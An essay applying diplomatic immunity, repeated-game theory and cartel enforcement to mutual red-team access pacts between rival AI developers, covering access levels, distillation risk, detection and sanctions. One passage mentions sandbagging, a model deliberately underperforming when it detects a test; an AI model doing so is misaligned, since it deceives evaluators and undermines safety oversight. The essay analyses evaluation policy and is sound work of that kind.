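# What Diplomatic Immunity Implies for Mutual Red-Team Access Between AI Developers

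## Diplomatic protection and cross-lab testing: what each side grants

Diplomatic immunity is the set of rules that protects foreign diplomats from arrest, search and prosecution by the state hosting them. States follow these rules unusually well, and a common explanation is that each has its own diplomats abroad who would suffer if it broke them. AI developers have begun to make one another a loosely similar promise to let competitors test their models for safety problems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. An access pact is such an arrangement between two or more developers.

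Suppose two rival developers sign a mutual red-team access agreement, and each gives the other's testers accounts and a version of its newest model with some of the filters off. A few months later, one of them sees a gain in cheating or leaving. It could train its next model on the answers its testers have collected, give the other side a test version that behaves better than the real one, or close the other side's accounts a week before a big launch. Diplomatic practice suggests that reciprocity would hold it to the agreement. Each side makes its treatment of the other depend on how the other behaves, so a developer that cheats should expect to be cheated in return or to lose its own access. The strength of that threat depends first on what each side hands over.

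### The rules that protect diplomats

The sending state employs a diplomat, and the receiving state accepts the diplomat into its territory. *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction that the international lawyer Eileen Denza wrote for the United Nations in 2009, traces the rules between them to the heralds of ancient Greece and India, who needed safe passage for enemies to negotiate. Protection mattered less under Rome and Byzantium because both empires sought to subjugate their neighbours rather than coexist with them. It revived in the sixteenth century, when sovereigns began to spare even ambassadors they suspected of plotting against them.

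Eighty-one states met in Vienna in 1961 and wrote these customs into a treaty, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. It came into force three years later, and almost every state is now a party. Article 22 makes a mission's premises inviolable, so the police may not enter without the consent of the head of mission, even in an emergency. The receiving state must also protect the building against intruders. Article 27 guarantees free communication between the mission and its government. Article 29 makes the diplomat's person inviolable, so the receiving state may not arrest or detain them. Article 31 gives the diplomat immunity from the receiving state's criminal courts and, with some exceptions, from its civil courts, though the sending state can waive that immunity.

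The negotiators knew that visitors would abuse some of these protections. Before 1961, a state that suspected contraband in a diplomatic bag, which carries a mission's official papers and articles, could challenge the courier. The sending state then chose between taking the bag back unopened and letting officials of both governments inspect it. After a long dispute, the drafters dropped that option, and Article 27 now forbids the receiving state to open or hold the bag, whatever it suspects. Denza regards secure communication as probably the most essential immunity, which helps explain why states gave up the power to check.

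Some embassy staff have narrower immunity. Secretaries and translators are fully immune from criminal proceedings, but they can be sued if they hit a pedestrian while driving off duty. The principle throughout is that a mission gets only the immunity it needs to function.

Denza attributes states' compliance in large part to reciprocity. Every state both sends and receives representatives, and those it sends abroad are "in a sense hostages" who may suffer if it breaks the rules at home. But she also credits the stability of those rules, which had hardly changed in 200 years, and the absence of opposing blocs with different interests at the Vienna conference. The exception was wireless transmitters. In 1961 only technically advanced states operated them in their embassies, so states were not in the same position on this question, and it was probably the most controversial of the conference.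 Reciprocity thus worked among parties whose interests already matched and who had long agreed on the rules. AI developers have no such long-agreed rules. As late as September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that no standards yet existed for what information evaluators working inside a company should see.

### What a developer can open to testers

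Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from security, where a red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). How much such a team finds in an AI model depends on the access the developer grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can limit: how far into the model the tester can see, how much non-public information the tester receives, and how many days the tester gets. Two rivals negotiating a pact would in practice be choosing a level of access between what every customer has and what only employees have.

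At minimum, a developer can offer access to its public interface. The tester types requests and reads answers as any customer would, which is enough to find many ordinary ways around the safeguards but not to establish what the model could do if they failed. Charnock and colleagues point out that the guardrails on a released product hide the upper end of its abilities and that usage limits may keep samples too small for firm statistics.

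Even at this level, the host grants permission to test. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, so a tester without permission risked losing their account or being sued. The host's risk is modest, since any customer can already collect the model's answers. A pact lets a tester collect more answers and gives them a good excuse for odd requests. Both help with distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

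A host can go further and relax some safeguards. It can switch off the separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. It can also show the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it replies. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had access to a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw chain of thought through a programming interface. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish.

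Such access lets a tester distinguish a model that can't do something from one that declines to. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), reading the chain of thought also let outside assessors identify sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. But this access also gives the host more to worry about. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could get a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack, and that leaked notes on weak filters would be valuable to attackers. Raw reasoning is also more useful for distillation than finished answers.

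All of this is still "black-box" testing, because the tester sees only what the model puts out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also uses the terms "grey-box" and "white-box". Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, it can also include the right to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access opens the internal workings in full. Each step catches dangerous behaviour that the one before can miss, but also reveals more of the design. A tester may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities alone. A tester with full access may recover some of the parameters, and conceivably the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box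 GPAI Evaluations* (2025) lists a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, which lets testers run any process on the system indirectly without copying its parameters.

When testers get access to a model matters as much as how deep that access is. OpenAI said in 2025 that by default it gave assessors models meant for the public or ready for production, and gave deeper access only where an evaluation required it. Testers who get an unreleased model can find a dangerous capability before the public has it, if they have enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

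Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further, arguing that tests on the final version come too late because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had a stake in the conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Early access also lets a competitor learn what the host is developing and how good it is. Developers guard this information closely, even from testers who sell no rival product. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, discloses that the nonprofit's staff will work with at least one internal-only model and may publish nothing about the results.

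The deepest level of access is to the company's records and staff. According to Anthropic, evaluators with access comparable to an employee's can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to the people involved. They can then check whether a company does what it has promised, which they can't establish by prompting its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this kind of access for a team from METR. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce gives less access. Transluce gets transcripts, selected internal evaluations and safety documents over six weeks, OpenAI vets the staff, and Transluce says the access is not "employee-like".

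METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In an access pact, the tester is one of those other developers. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit, see this material, but nothing in that precedent suggests it would let a competitor's employees read it.

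Charnock and colleagues are more hopeful about deep access in general. They think companies can probably contain the risks with methods used in other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, logs of who opened which file, temporary accounts, and supervised reading rooms. But their proposals concern independent third parties, and they worry that an evaluator who serves several companies might inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. A rival's tester would carry it to a competitor just by going back to work. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods for its four outside assessors, but disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest of a tester employed by a competitor.

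### Hosts, visitors and their breaches

Diplomacy and access pacts both involve a host and a visitor. The host is the state receiving diplomats, or the developer whose model is being tested, and it grants protection or access. The visitor is the state sending diplomats, or the developer doing the testing, and it uses what the host has granted. In a mutual arrangement, each party plays both roles and can cheat in either. A host breaches the agreement by withdrawing, violating or secretly weakening what it promised. A visitor breaches it by using the protection or access for a forbidden purpose.

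| | Diplomacy | Access pact |
|---|---|---|
| Host breach | Soldiers of the receiving state occupy an embassy | A developer promises its real model and secretly serves a tamer one |
| Visitor breach | A gunman fires from inside an embassy | A tester keeps the rival's outputs and trains its own model on them |

Congolese soldiers occupied Uganda's mission in Kinshasa and mistreated people there, and in 2005 the International Court of Justice upheld Uganda's claim over it. A more famous breach by a host state is Iran's acquiescence in the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979. In 1984, gunfire from the Libyan mission in London killed a policewoman. Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and everyone in the building left the country under immunity, including whoever had fired.

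A visitor can be harmed without a host breach. When terrorists bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, the host governments had no part in it. An AI developer whose test server fails during an evaluation is in a similar position, at least if the failure is accidental. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who lost access to AI systems during good-faith testing, without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A pact member who treated a partner this way would commit a host breach, but these cases were not breaches because no one had promised the researchers access.

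### Where immunity and access differ

The comparison is limited because a different party is at risk in each case. Diplomatic immunity protects the visitor from the host's police and courts. A visiting red team faces little comparable danger, since the host is unlikely to do anything worse than shut it out or mislead it. In an access pact, the host is the exposed party because it gives a competitor information about its model.

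The diplomatic mechanism carries over to red-team access to the extent that both rest on mutual exposure. A state that mistreats foreign diplomats has its own people in the other capital, where the injured government can retaliate against them. If the pact runs both ways, a developer that copies its rival's model has also opened its own model to that rival, who can copy it in return or withdraw access. But a developer cannot recall what a competitor has learned the way a government can bring home diplomats it fears for. If the developer discovers the copying late, cutting off access protects only its next model.

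This is a difference of degree, because embassies gather information too. Under Article 3 of the Vienna Convention, a mission's functions include finding out about conditions in the receiving state by lawful means and reporting on them. Article 24 bars the host from the mission's files, and Article 27 lets the mission send its reports home without the host reading them. A state that accepts an embassy therefore accepts a resident observer, but it does not agree to let that observer inside its ministries. A tester on the public interface is in roughly the position of a diplomat who reads the newspapers and goes to receptions. Access to training records and staff is more like a desk inside a ministry, which the Convention does not give to any diplomat, so the way states treat embassies offers little guidance to a developer considering such access for a rival.

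## How repeated dealings can make a promise of access hold

A pact between rivals has to hold even when one of them would do better by breaking it. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) traces this difficulty among states to the lack of any authority above them, which leaves a state unable to guarantee that it will keep its promises. AI developers do live under courts that enforce contracts, but a court is of limited use to a developer that can't prove its rival cheated, or that finds out a year late. It therefore matters how far a pact could hold if the only penalty for breaking it were the loss of the pact. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a fairly exact answer.

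### One round of testing

Take two developers and treat one exchange of test access as a round. Each developer either keeps the pact or secretly cheats, whether as host or as visitor. Four letters stand for what a developer gets out of the round:

- R, if both keep the pact. Outside experts find flaws in each model, and each side learns something about the other's.
- T, if it cheats while the other keeps the pact.
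- S, if it keeps the pact while the other cheats.
- P, if neither keeps the pact, which amounts to having no pact.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The points in this table are illustrative and are not based on data from real companies.

| This developer's payoff | The other keeps the pact | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pact | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Cheats | T = 5 | P = 1 |

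A developer scores more by cheating whatever the other side does: 5 points instead of 3 against an honest partner, and 1 instead of 0 against a cheat. Two developers who meet only once will therefore both cheat and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) use the same four numbers in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* and describe them as the most common in the literature. They also require 2R to be larger than T + S, which ensures that two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns at cheating each other.

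### What the next round is worth

Suppose instead that the developers expect to test each other's models repeatedly. Each developer weighs future rounds by its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, ten points in the next round are worth nine points now.

Suppose also that both follow a blunt rule: keep the pact as long as the other side has kept it, and after the first breach withdraw for good. A developer that stays honest then collects R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1−δ) in total. A developer that cheats collects T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

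R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and collecting the terms gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the illustrative payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to cheat. Each developer has to meet the condition with its own payoffs and its own δ, so one impatient developer is enough to make the pact fail. Even when both meet it, cooperation is possible but not assured, because if each expects the other to cheat in every round, cheating is still the best reply.

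The length of a round also matters. A quarterly δ of 0.9 is equivalent to a yearly δ of about 0.66 (0.9⁴). If the payoffs grow in proportion to the length of the round, the threshold stays at 0.5 and the margin above it shrinks from 0.4 to 0.16. So two developers who exchange a little access every quarter have a more stable arrangement than two who open everything once a year.

### Missed breaches and uncertain futures

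The blunt rule assumes that the victim always notices. Let q be the chance that it notices a breach. Cheating brings an immediate gain of T−R. If the victim notices, the cheat loses R−P in every round from the next one on, a loss worth δ(R−P)/(1−δ) today. Cooperation holds if the gain is no larger than the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

T−R ≤ qδ(R−P)/(1−δ).

The same inequality covers a developer that plans to cheat in every round until the other side notices, because each new round offers it the same gain at the same risk. (This assumes that a breach missed in its own round never comes to light. If old breaches can surface later, the effective q is higher.)

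The relationship may also stop mattering to one of the parties, which might go bankrupt, merge, or get so far ahead that it no longer wants its rivals' tests. The ending risk, h, is the probability that this happens in a given round. The next round then counts only with probability 1−h, so δ(1−h) replaces δ throughout. The following figures use the illustrative payoffs.

| Chance of noticing a breach (q) | Lowest δ at which the pact holds, with no ending risk | Highest ending risk per round the pact survives at δ = 0.9 |
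|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | the pact fails even at zero |

The last column equals 1 − threshold/0.9. With certain detection, for instance, 1 − 0.5/0.9 is about 0.44, so the promise can hold even if there is nearly an even chance that the two developers will not meet again. If they catch one breach in four, they need to be fairly sure of meeting again. If they catch fewer than about one in nine, the promise fails at this δ even if they are certain to meet again.

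The inequality also covers a one-time temptation. At δ = 0.9 with no ending risk, the right-hand side is 18 points when detection is certain and 4.5 when q is 0.25. Both exceed the ordinary gain from cheating, which is 2, so the pact holds. But if a rival one day submitted a model so good that copying it would bring a gain of 5 points, the pact would hold only in the first case. With an ending risk of 10% and q at 0.25, the right-hand side falls to about 2.1, barely above the ordinary gain.

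In diplomacy, both numbers are favourable when the breach is the arrest of a diplomat or the invasion of an embassy. The injured state learns of it almost at once, and both governments usually expect to be dealing with each other decades later. But q is much lower when the breach is smuggling contraband in a diplomatic bag, because nobody may open the bag.

### A last round that both can see coming

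A pact is weaker if it could end after any round, and it can fail completely if both sides know which round is the last. Suppose two developers agree to exactly four rounds of testing. In the fourth, neither has any future access to lose, so both cheat. Both foresee this in the third round and know that cooperating won't prevent it, so they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to the second round and then the first, so both cheat from the start, however patient they are.

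Knowing when a game will end can help players in practice too. Glynatsi and Knight ran 45,686 computer tournaments of the repeated dilemma among programs drawn from 195 strategies. One strategy, DoubleCrosser, is set to cheat in the last two rounds. It was among the fifteen best when the number of rounds was fixed, but not when each match had a chance of stopping after every turn.

Developers can avoid a fixed end date by making their pact run until one of them leaves, but this helps less if the pact also requires notice. If a developer must announce its withdrawal sixty days ahead, the announcement creates a known last round, and its partner has sixty days of access to a model it will never see again. A safer clause would suspend access on both sides as soon as either gave notice.

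### False alarms

So far, only companies that cheated have lost the pact, but in practice the evidence of cheating is less clear. A rival's new model may resemble a company's own because both companies trained on the same web pages, and a test server may slow down for ordinary reasons. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes how this kind of doubt affects a cartel, a group of firms that hold down their output to keep prices high. A cartel's enforcement problem is similar to that of a safety pact. Each firm gains by secretly producing more than its share, and none can see what the others produce. They all see the market price, but it falls both when someone cheats and when customers happen to buy less.

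The firms in the model agree on a trigger price and restrict output while the price stays above it. When the price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. Each firm can work out what the others will find profitable, and with the trigger set correctly, nobody cheats. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. The firms know that no one is to blame, but they have to go through with the price war because if they ignored a low price, overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would start doing it.

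In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks, so a cartel whose members never cheat still has about one price war a year. They chose figures close to those Porter had estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s.

False alarms can enter the access condition in the same way. Let f be the chance that an honest round sets off an alarm, let q be the chance that a round with a breach does, and suppose that any alarm ends the pact for good. Cooperation then requires

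T−R ≤ δ(q−f)(R−P)/(1−δ(1−f)).

A higher false-alarm rate, f, reduces the numerator, because a developer that may lose the pact anyway has less reason to comply, and raises the denominator, because a pact that is likely to end by mistake is worth less. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.25, the right-hand side was 4.5 without false alarms. It falls to about 2.5 if 5% of honest rounds set off an alarm, and drops below the 2 points a cheat can gain once f passes about 7%. A developer that becomes more suspicious to catch more breaches can therefore weaken the pact if it also raises more false alarms.

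A suspension of fixed length, like the cartel's price wars, limits the harm from mistakes. If breaches always come to light and there are no false alarms, a suspension of two rounds is enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9. If only one breach in four comes to light, the suspension has to last six rounds. Green and Porter also mention Porter's result that cartel members do best to give up some profit in good times, because they can then punish each other less often and for less time. Developers would do the equivalent by settling for shallower access than they would like. A tester with less to steal has a smaller T, so the partner can use shorter suspensions.

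The cartel model fits an access pact badly in two respects. Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, which frontier AI is not. They also assume that all firms watch the same price, so everyone knows when a punishment has begun and why. A developer that suspects copying is usually the only one with the evidence. If it suspends access, an innocent partner will see a breach by the host and may retaliate. Two developers do have one advantage over a cartel, whose firms cannot tell which of them has cheated and have to punish everyone. In a pact of two, each developer has only one possible suspect. Green and Porter think it natural to suppose that firms make their bargain explicitly, given how closely they have to coordinate. Two developers would have at least as much reason to write down which findings trigger a suspension and how long it lasts.

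### Permanent withdrawal or an answer in kind

Ending the pact for good is the harshest response available within it, and the best-known results about repeated games favour a milder one. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs that people submitted played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and he ranked them by average score. Tit for Tat, a simple program suggested by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* attributes its success to never cheating first, retaliating at once, and returning to cooperation as soon as its opponent does.

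This forgiveness makes cheating easier to get away with. Against Tit for Tat, a developer can cheat once for T, accept S in the next round while its partner retaliates, and then go back to collecting R. That is unprofitable only if T + δS ≤ R + δR, which means δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S). With the illustrative payoffs, the threshold is 2/3, compared with 1/2 under permanent withdrawal. If δ is between those values, the threat of ending the pact would deter a developer from cheating, but the threat of one round of retaliation would not.

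Tit for Tat also handles mistakes badly. If one developer retaliates because it wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, the other copies the retaliation in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperating. They then keep taking turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern. Later strategies try to break this cycle. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two breaches in a row, and Generous Tit for Tat leaves some breaches unpunished.

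Tit for Tat did not do well in the much larger tournaments that Glynatsi and Knight ran. On a scale where 0 is first place and 1 is last, its best median result was 0.34, in matches of fixed length without noise. When each match had a random chance of stopping after every turn, programs that mostly cheated took most of the top places, and one that always cheats came second. But Glynatsi and Knight drew the chance of stopping from the whole range between 0 and 1, so many of these matches ended almost immediately. In tournaments where that chance was below 10%, the leaders included Grudger, which cooperates until the first breach and then withdraws permanently, as in the formulas above.

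Cheats took over at an ending risk of about 10%, although with these payoffs and no other discounting the formula allows cooperation up to 50%. This is probably because the formula assumes a partner that is certain to withdraw after a breach, while a tournament also contains programs that forgive too much and others that cheat from the start. The 44% in the table above is therefore a ceiling, because a developer that doubts whether its rival would cut off access has less reason to be honest than the formula implies.

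Such doubt is reasonable when the threatened punishment is permanent. After a breach, both sides would gain by reconciling, since R is better than P. If the cheat expects this to happen quickly, the threat loses most of its deterrent effect. A suspension of fixed length is a more believable threat because the victim gives up less by carrying it out. An access pact also allows partial sanctions, since access comes in degrees. A developer with a grievance can withdraw access to the raw chain of thought or to the model without safeguards, but let the other side's testers keep using the public interface. It then keeps some of the pact's benefit and can withdraw more access if the breaches continue.

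### Matching favours and general obligation

Both rules depend on exact exchange between two parties. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, calls this specific reciprocity, in which named partners trade things of equal value, as players do in a prisoner's dilemma. In what he calls diffuse reciprocity, a party behaves well towards a whole group out of a general sense of obligation and expects decent treatment from the group over time, without requiring an equal return from each member.

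Specific reciprocity suits a two-party pact because both sides know what they have promised, but it can be hard to decide what counts as equal. Ten days with one developer's best unreleased model are not worth the same as ten days with another's year-old product, and a company whose models need few fixes gains less from having competitors look for flaws. The side that comes out worse can see each imbalance as a breach, and under Tit for Tat a perceived breach is enough to start a round of retaliation.

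A wider group can tolerate more imbalance, and it can also punish more heavily. Suppose a developer has pacts with four others, and all four withdraw if any of them catches it cheating. Cheating one partner gains the developer 2 points but risks the benefits of all four pacts. With q at 0.25, the threshold for δ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the same as for a single partner that always notices. Because cheating one partner already puts all four pacts at risk, a developer that cheats would do better to cheat all four at once. If each partner has its own independent chance of noticing, the threshold is then about 0.59, still far below 0.8.

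The group has this effect only if its members punish breaches that harm someone else. Each member would have to give up its own working pact with the violator, perhaps without having seen the evidence. Diffuse obligation would have to motivate them to do this, and they would have to share enough evidence to agree on who cheated.

### When one side would rather have no pact

All of this assumes that both developers prefer a working pact to none. If P is higher than R for one of them, repeated dealings cannot make its promise hold. *‘Cooperation under Anarchy’ by Oye, 1985*, a summary of the essay on states' promises, reports that Oye calls this situation "deadlock" and attributes it to an absence of mutual interest. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 4, the threshold (T−R)/(T−P) is 2, and no discount factor can exceed 1. In the version with imperfect detection, R−P is negative, so the developer gains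 from losing the pact and the threat of withdrawal does not deter it.

A developer with a clear technical lead could easily be in this position. It would show its rivals more than it learned from them, and it might value their testers' findings less than its secrets. From outside, its refusal to take part would look much like bad faith in a prisoner's dilemma. Better detection and longer horizons help in a prisoner's dilemma, but in deadlock somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by limiting the pact to shallower access, paying the leader, or making testing a condition of something else the leader wants.

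The better independent evaluators are, the harder it is to sustain a pact between rivals. A developer that can have its models tested by METR or Apollo Research loses less when the pact collapses, so its P is higher. Raising P from 1 to 2 in the illustrative payoffs moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67 with certain detection, and from 0.8 to 0.89 with q at 0.25. At δ = 0.9, the pact with weak detection could then survive an ending risk of only about 1% per round, down from 11%. Independent testing is still worthwhile because it protects the public whether or not rivals cooperate.

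Sometimes neither side gains by cheating, because the payoff from mutual cooperation (R) is at least as high as the payoff from cheating while the other side cooperates (T). The parties then keep their promises without any threat, and an observer may mistakenly attribute this to reciprocity.

### Do ambassadors owe their safety to this game?

In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), the lawyers Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner made that last point about international law in general. They examined rules that states are supposed to follow out of long practice and a sense of legal duty, using cases on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and jurisdiction at sea. They concluded that most of these supposed rules reflect states doing what suited them anyway, and that the rest come from coercion by a stronger state or from repeated prisoner's dilemmas between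 pairs of states.

One explanation for the immunity of ambassadors is that governments face the same dilemma repeatedly. A government would sometimes gain by arresting a foreign ambassador or seizing the embassy's papers, but it holds back because the other government could do the same in return. Denza had this threat in mind when she called diplomats hostages. On this view, the apparent worldwide rule consists of many separate bargains between pairs of states, which resemble one another because each pair faces similar payoffs.

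If that is correct, compliance should vary between pairs of states. A government should be more likely to break the rule when it no longer cares about future relations with the other state, when a breach offers an unusual gain, or when it has few people in the other capital. States outside the dispute should do little about a breach. Rules should be hardest to agree on where only one side has something to lose. The 1961 dispute over wireless transmitters, which only some states operated, fits this last prediction.

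According to Guzman, the most controversial claims in Goldsmith and Posner's 2005 book *The Limits of International Law* are that customary law has no independent influence on how states behave, and that treaties are unlikely to solve collective action problems among many nations. Goldsmith and Posner do accept that a treaty between two states can solve some problems of cooperation. An access pact between two developers most resembles such a treaty, so even their sceptical account gives some reason to think it could work. It gives less reason to think a pact among ten developers could.

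Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, accepts the assumption that states are rational but argues that law can still constrain them, including in ways that Goldsmith and Posner reject. A government may honour a rule towards a weak state, for instance, because breaking it would make stronger states warier of its promises. Similarly, in the four-partner example above, a group can enforce a rule that one pair could not, provided the other members hear about breaches and respond to them. Guzman has the stronger theoretical argument, but neither side's formulas can establish how often third parties actually respond, which requires evidence from the historical record.

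Other critics doubt that self-interested calculation can account for the behaviour at all. *Translation of Common Sense* reports the legal scholar Berman's view that the 2005 book is better understood as an ideological vision than as a description of how states act. The paper also objects to discussing rational-choice theories of law apart from their social and political setting. Applied to embassies, this kind of objection suggests other reasons for compliance. Officials may regard the rule as legitimate and feel bound by it, or they may follow it from habit, without considering the alternatives. Domestic law may also leave them no choice. In the United States, the Diplomatic Relations Act of 1978 requires a court to dismiss a case against anyone entitled to diplomatic immunity, so the judge need not think about American diplomats abroad.

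A defender of the two-party theory can plausibly answer that legislators pass such statutes, and leave them in force, because their own diplomats benefit. Even so, a statute or a habit keeps working for some time after the original incentive weakens, while a bare calculation of advantage changes as soon as the incentives do. Both explanations predict ordinary compliance, so observing it doesn't help us choose between them. Green and Porter describe the same problem with cartels. When a threat deters perfectly, nobody ever carries it out, and an outsider has trouble telling whether it was there. The informative cases are those in which a government had little to fear from retaliation or a great deal to gain from a breach.

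The disagreement matters more for developers than for states. If habit, legitimacy and domestic law provide much of the protection for embassies, then reciprocity alone can do less than the success of diplomatic immunity suggests. A new access pact would have no established habits or dedicated statute to support it, so at first it would depend almost entirely on whether each developer's payoffs, detection and horizon satisfied the inequality.

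## How states punish breaches of diplomatic law

States have had centuries to learn which punishments a relationship between rivals can survive. Denza's account of diplomats as mutual hostages rests on consent, since two states exchange embassies only if both agree. Even a government that only restricts a foreign embassy's privileges, or slights it in matters of protocol, may face retaliation against its own embassy.

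Embassy radio was the exception in 1961 because many states had no transmitters abroad that others could shut down in return. The states that had transmitters wanted the right to install and use them without the host's consent. The others worried that embassies, which their own officials could not enter, would broadcast propaganda or break telecommunications rules. They had enough votes in committee to pass an amendment, against the wishes of all the major states, that required the host's consent and "proper arrangements" for using the transmitter under local law. The full conference kept the consent requirement but deleted "proper arrangements", which might have implied a right to inspect.

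Only one side could threaten retaliation, so the delegates had to bargain. They agreed to give the host a veto and the visitor secrecy.

Denza's account of diplomats as hostages leaves open what a host state may do to them. The Vienna Convention allows the host state to withdraw much of what it grants foreign diplomats, but not to harm them.

### From a protest to a break in relations

The mildest response is a protest. A state gives up almost nothing by protesting, and a government that doubts more will follow can ignore it. In March 1984, after bombs went off in London and Manchester, the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, warned Libya that a repetition was bound to have a serious effect on relations, according to his statement to Parliament on 1 May (Hansard, 1984). Between the warning and that statement, someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot a policewoman dead.

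States can also respond with matching restrictions. Article 47 of the Convention forbids a host to discriminate between states, but lets it apply a rule restrictively to a mission if that mission's government applies the same rule restrictively to the host's own mission. *Reciprocation as a Means of Curtailing Diplomatic Immunity Abuse* (Goodman, 1989) describes a similar dispute over access to recreational facilities, which the Convention does not mention. Officials in Glen Cove, on Long Island, heard a rumour that an estate rented by Soviet representatives to the United Nations was full of listening equipment. The town received no property tax from the estate, so it demanded a large fee before the Soviets could use its beach, golf course and tennis courts. The Soviet government responded by withdrawing the American embassy's beach privileges.

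Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act of this sort a retorsion. A reprisal, or countermeasure, is an act that would be illegal if it were not a response to an earlier wrong. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. *Diplomatic law and unilateral remedies* (1994) gives two examples from August 1986. The United States cut off the telephones of the Polish and Czechoslovak embassies in Washington after similar disconnections at its own embassies in Warsaw and Prague. It also imposed local taxes on 66 embassies whose governments had imposed the same taxes on American ones. The earlier disconnections broke the guarantee of free communication in Article 27, so the American response presumably did too. The jurist Jean Salmon accepted that states take such measures but considered them illegal.

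Under Article 9, a host can also declare a diplomat persona non grata, meaning unacceptable, at any time and without giving a reason. The sending state must then recall the diplomat or end their functions at the mission. If it refuses, the host may stop recognising the person as a member of the mission, and their immunity soon lapses. The International Court of Justice (1980) explained that no reason is required because abuse is often hard to prove, and because it can be difficult to tell espionage from the lawful reporting on the host country that a mission is supposed to do.

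A host state can expel a diplomat without explanation, so it can act on a suspicion that would never stand up in court. If it expels an innocent person, the harm is limited, because the sending state can usually send somebody else and the embassy stays open. Two AI developers could copy this rule by letting each host exclude a named tester without explanation, on condition that the partner may send a replacement. The host could then act on a suspicion about one tester without accusing the whole company.

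The final sanction is to break off relations and close the mission. Article 45 still requires the host to respect and protect the mission's premises, property and archives, and a third state can look after the absent government's interests. Governments seldom break off relations. Between the end of the Second World War and 1984, Britain did so only with Albania, Uganda and Argentina, and according to Howe, no British government had ever done so over an abuse of immunity.

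### Matched expulsions after the Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018 a military-grade nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and the British prime minister, Theresa May, held the Russian state responsible. May (2018) told Parliament in *PM Commons Statement on Salisbury incident response* that Britain would expel 23 Russian diplomats it had identified as undeclared intelligence officers, giving them a week to leave. Britain had expelled four after the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian officer, a response that Chatham House calls "underwhelming".

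Russia expelled 23 British diplomats in return and closed a British consulate. Russian diplomats call this a "mirror answer", according to ABC News' *Russia-UK expulsions have targeted scores over past decades*. Britain's allies then expelled Russians too. *British Police Say Skripals Probably Poisoned At Home* reports that 28 countries, including Britain, expelled more than 150 Russians in total, far more than in the spying disputes of the Cold War. The United States expelled 60 and ordered the Russian consulate in Seattle to close, while Ukraine expelled 13 and Canada four, according to a CTV News list. Moscow answered Washington by expelling 60 Americans and closing the US consulate in St Petersburg, as the Oman Observer's *Russia hits back with tit-for-tat expulsions* reported.

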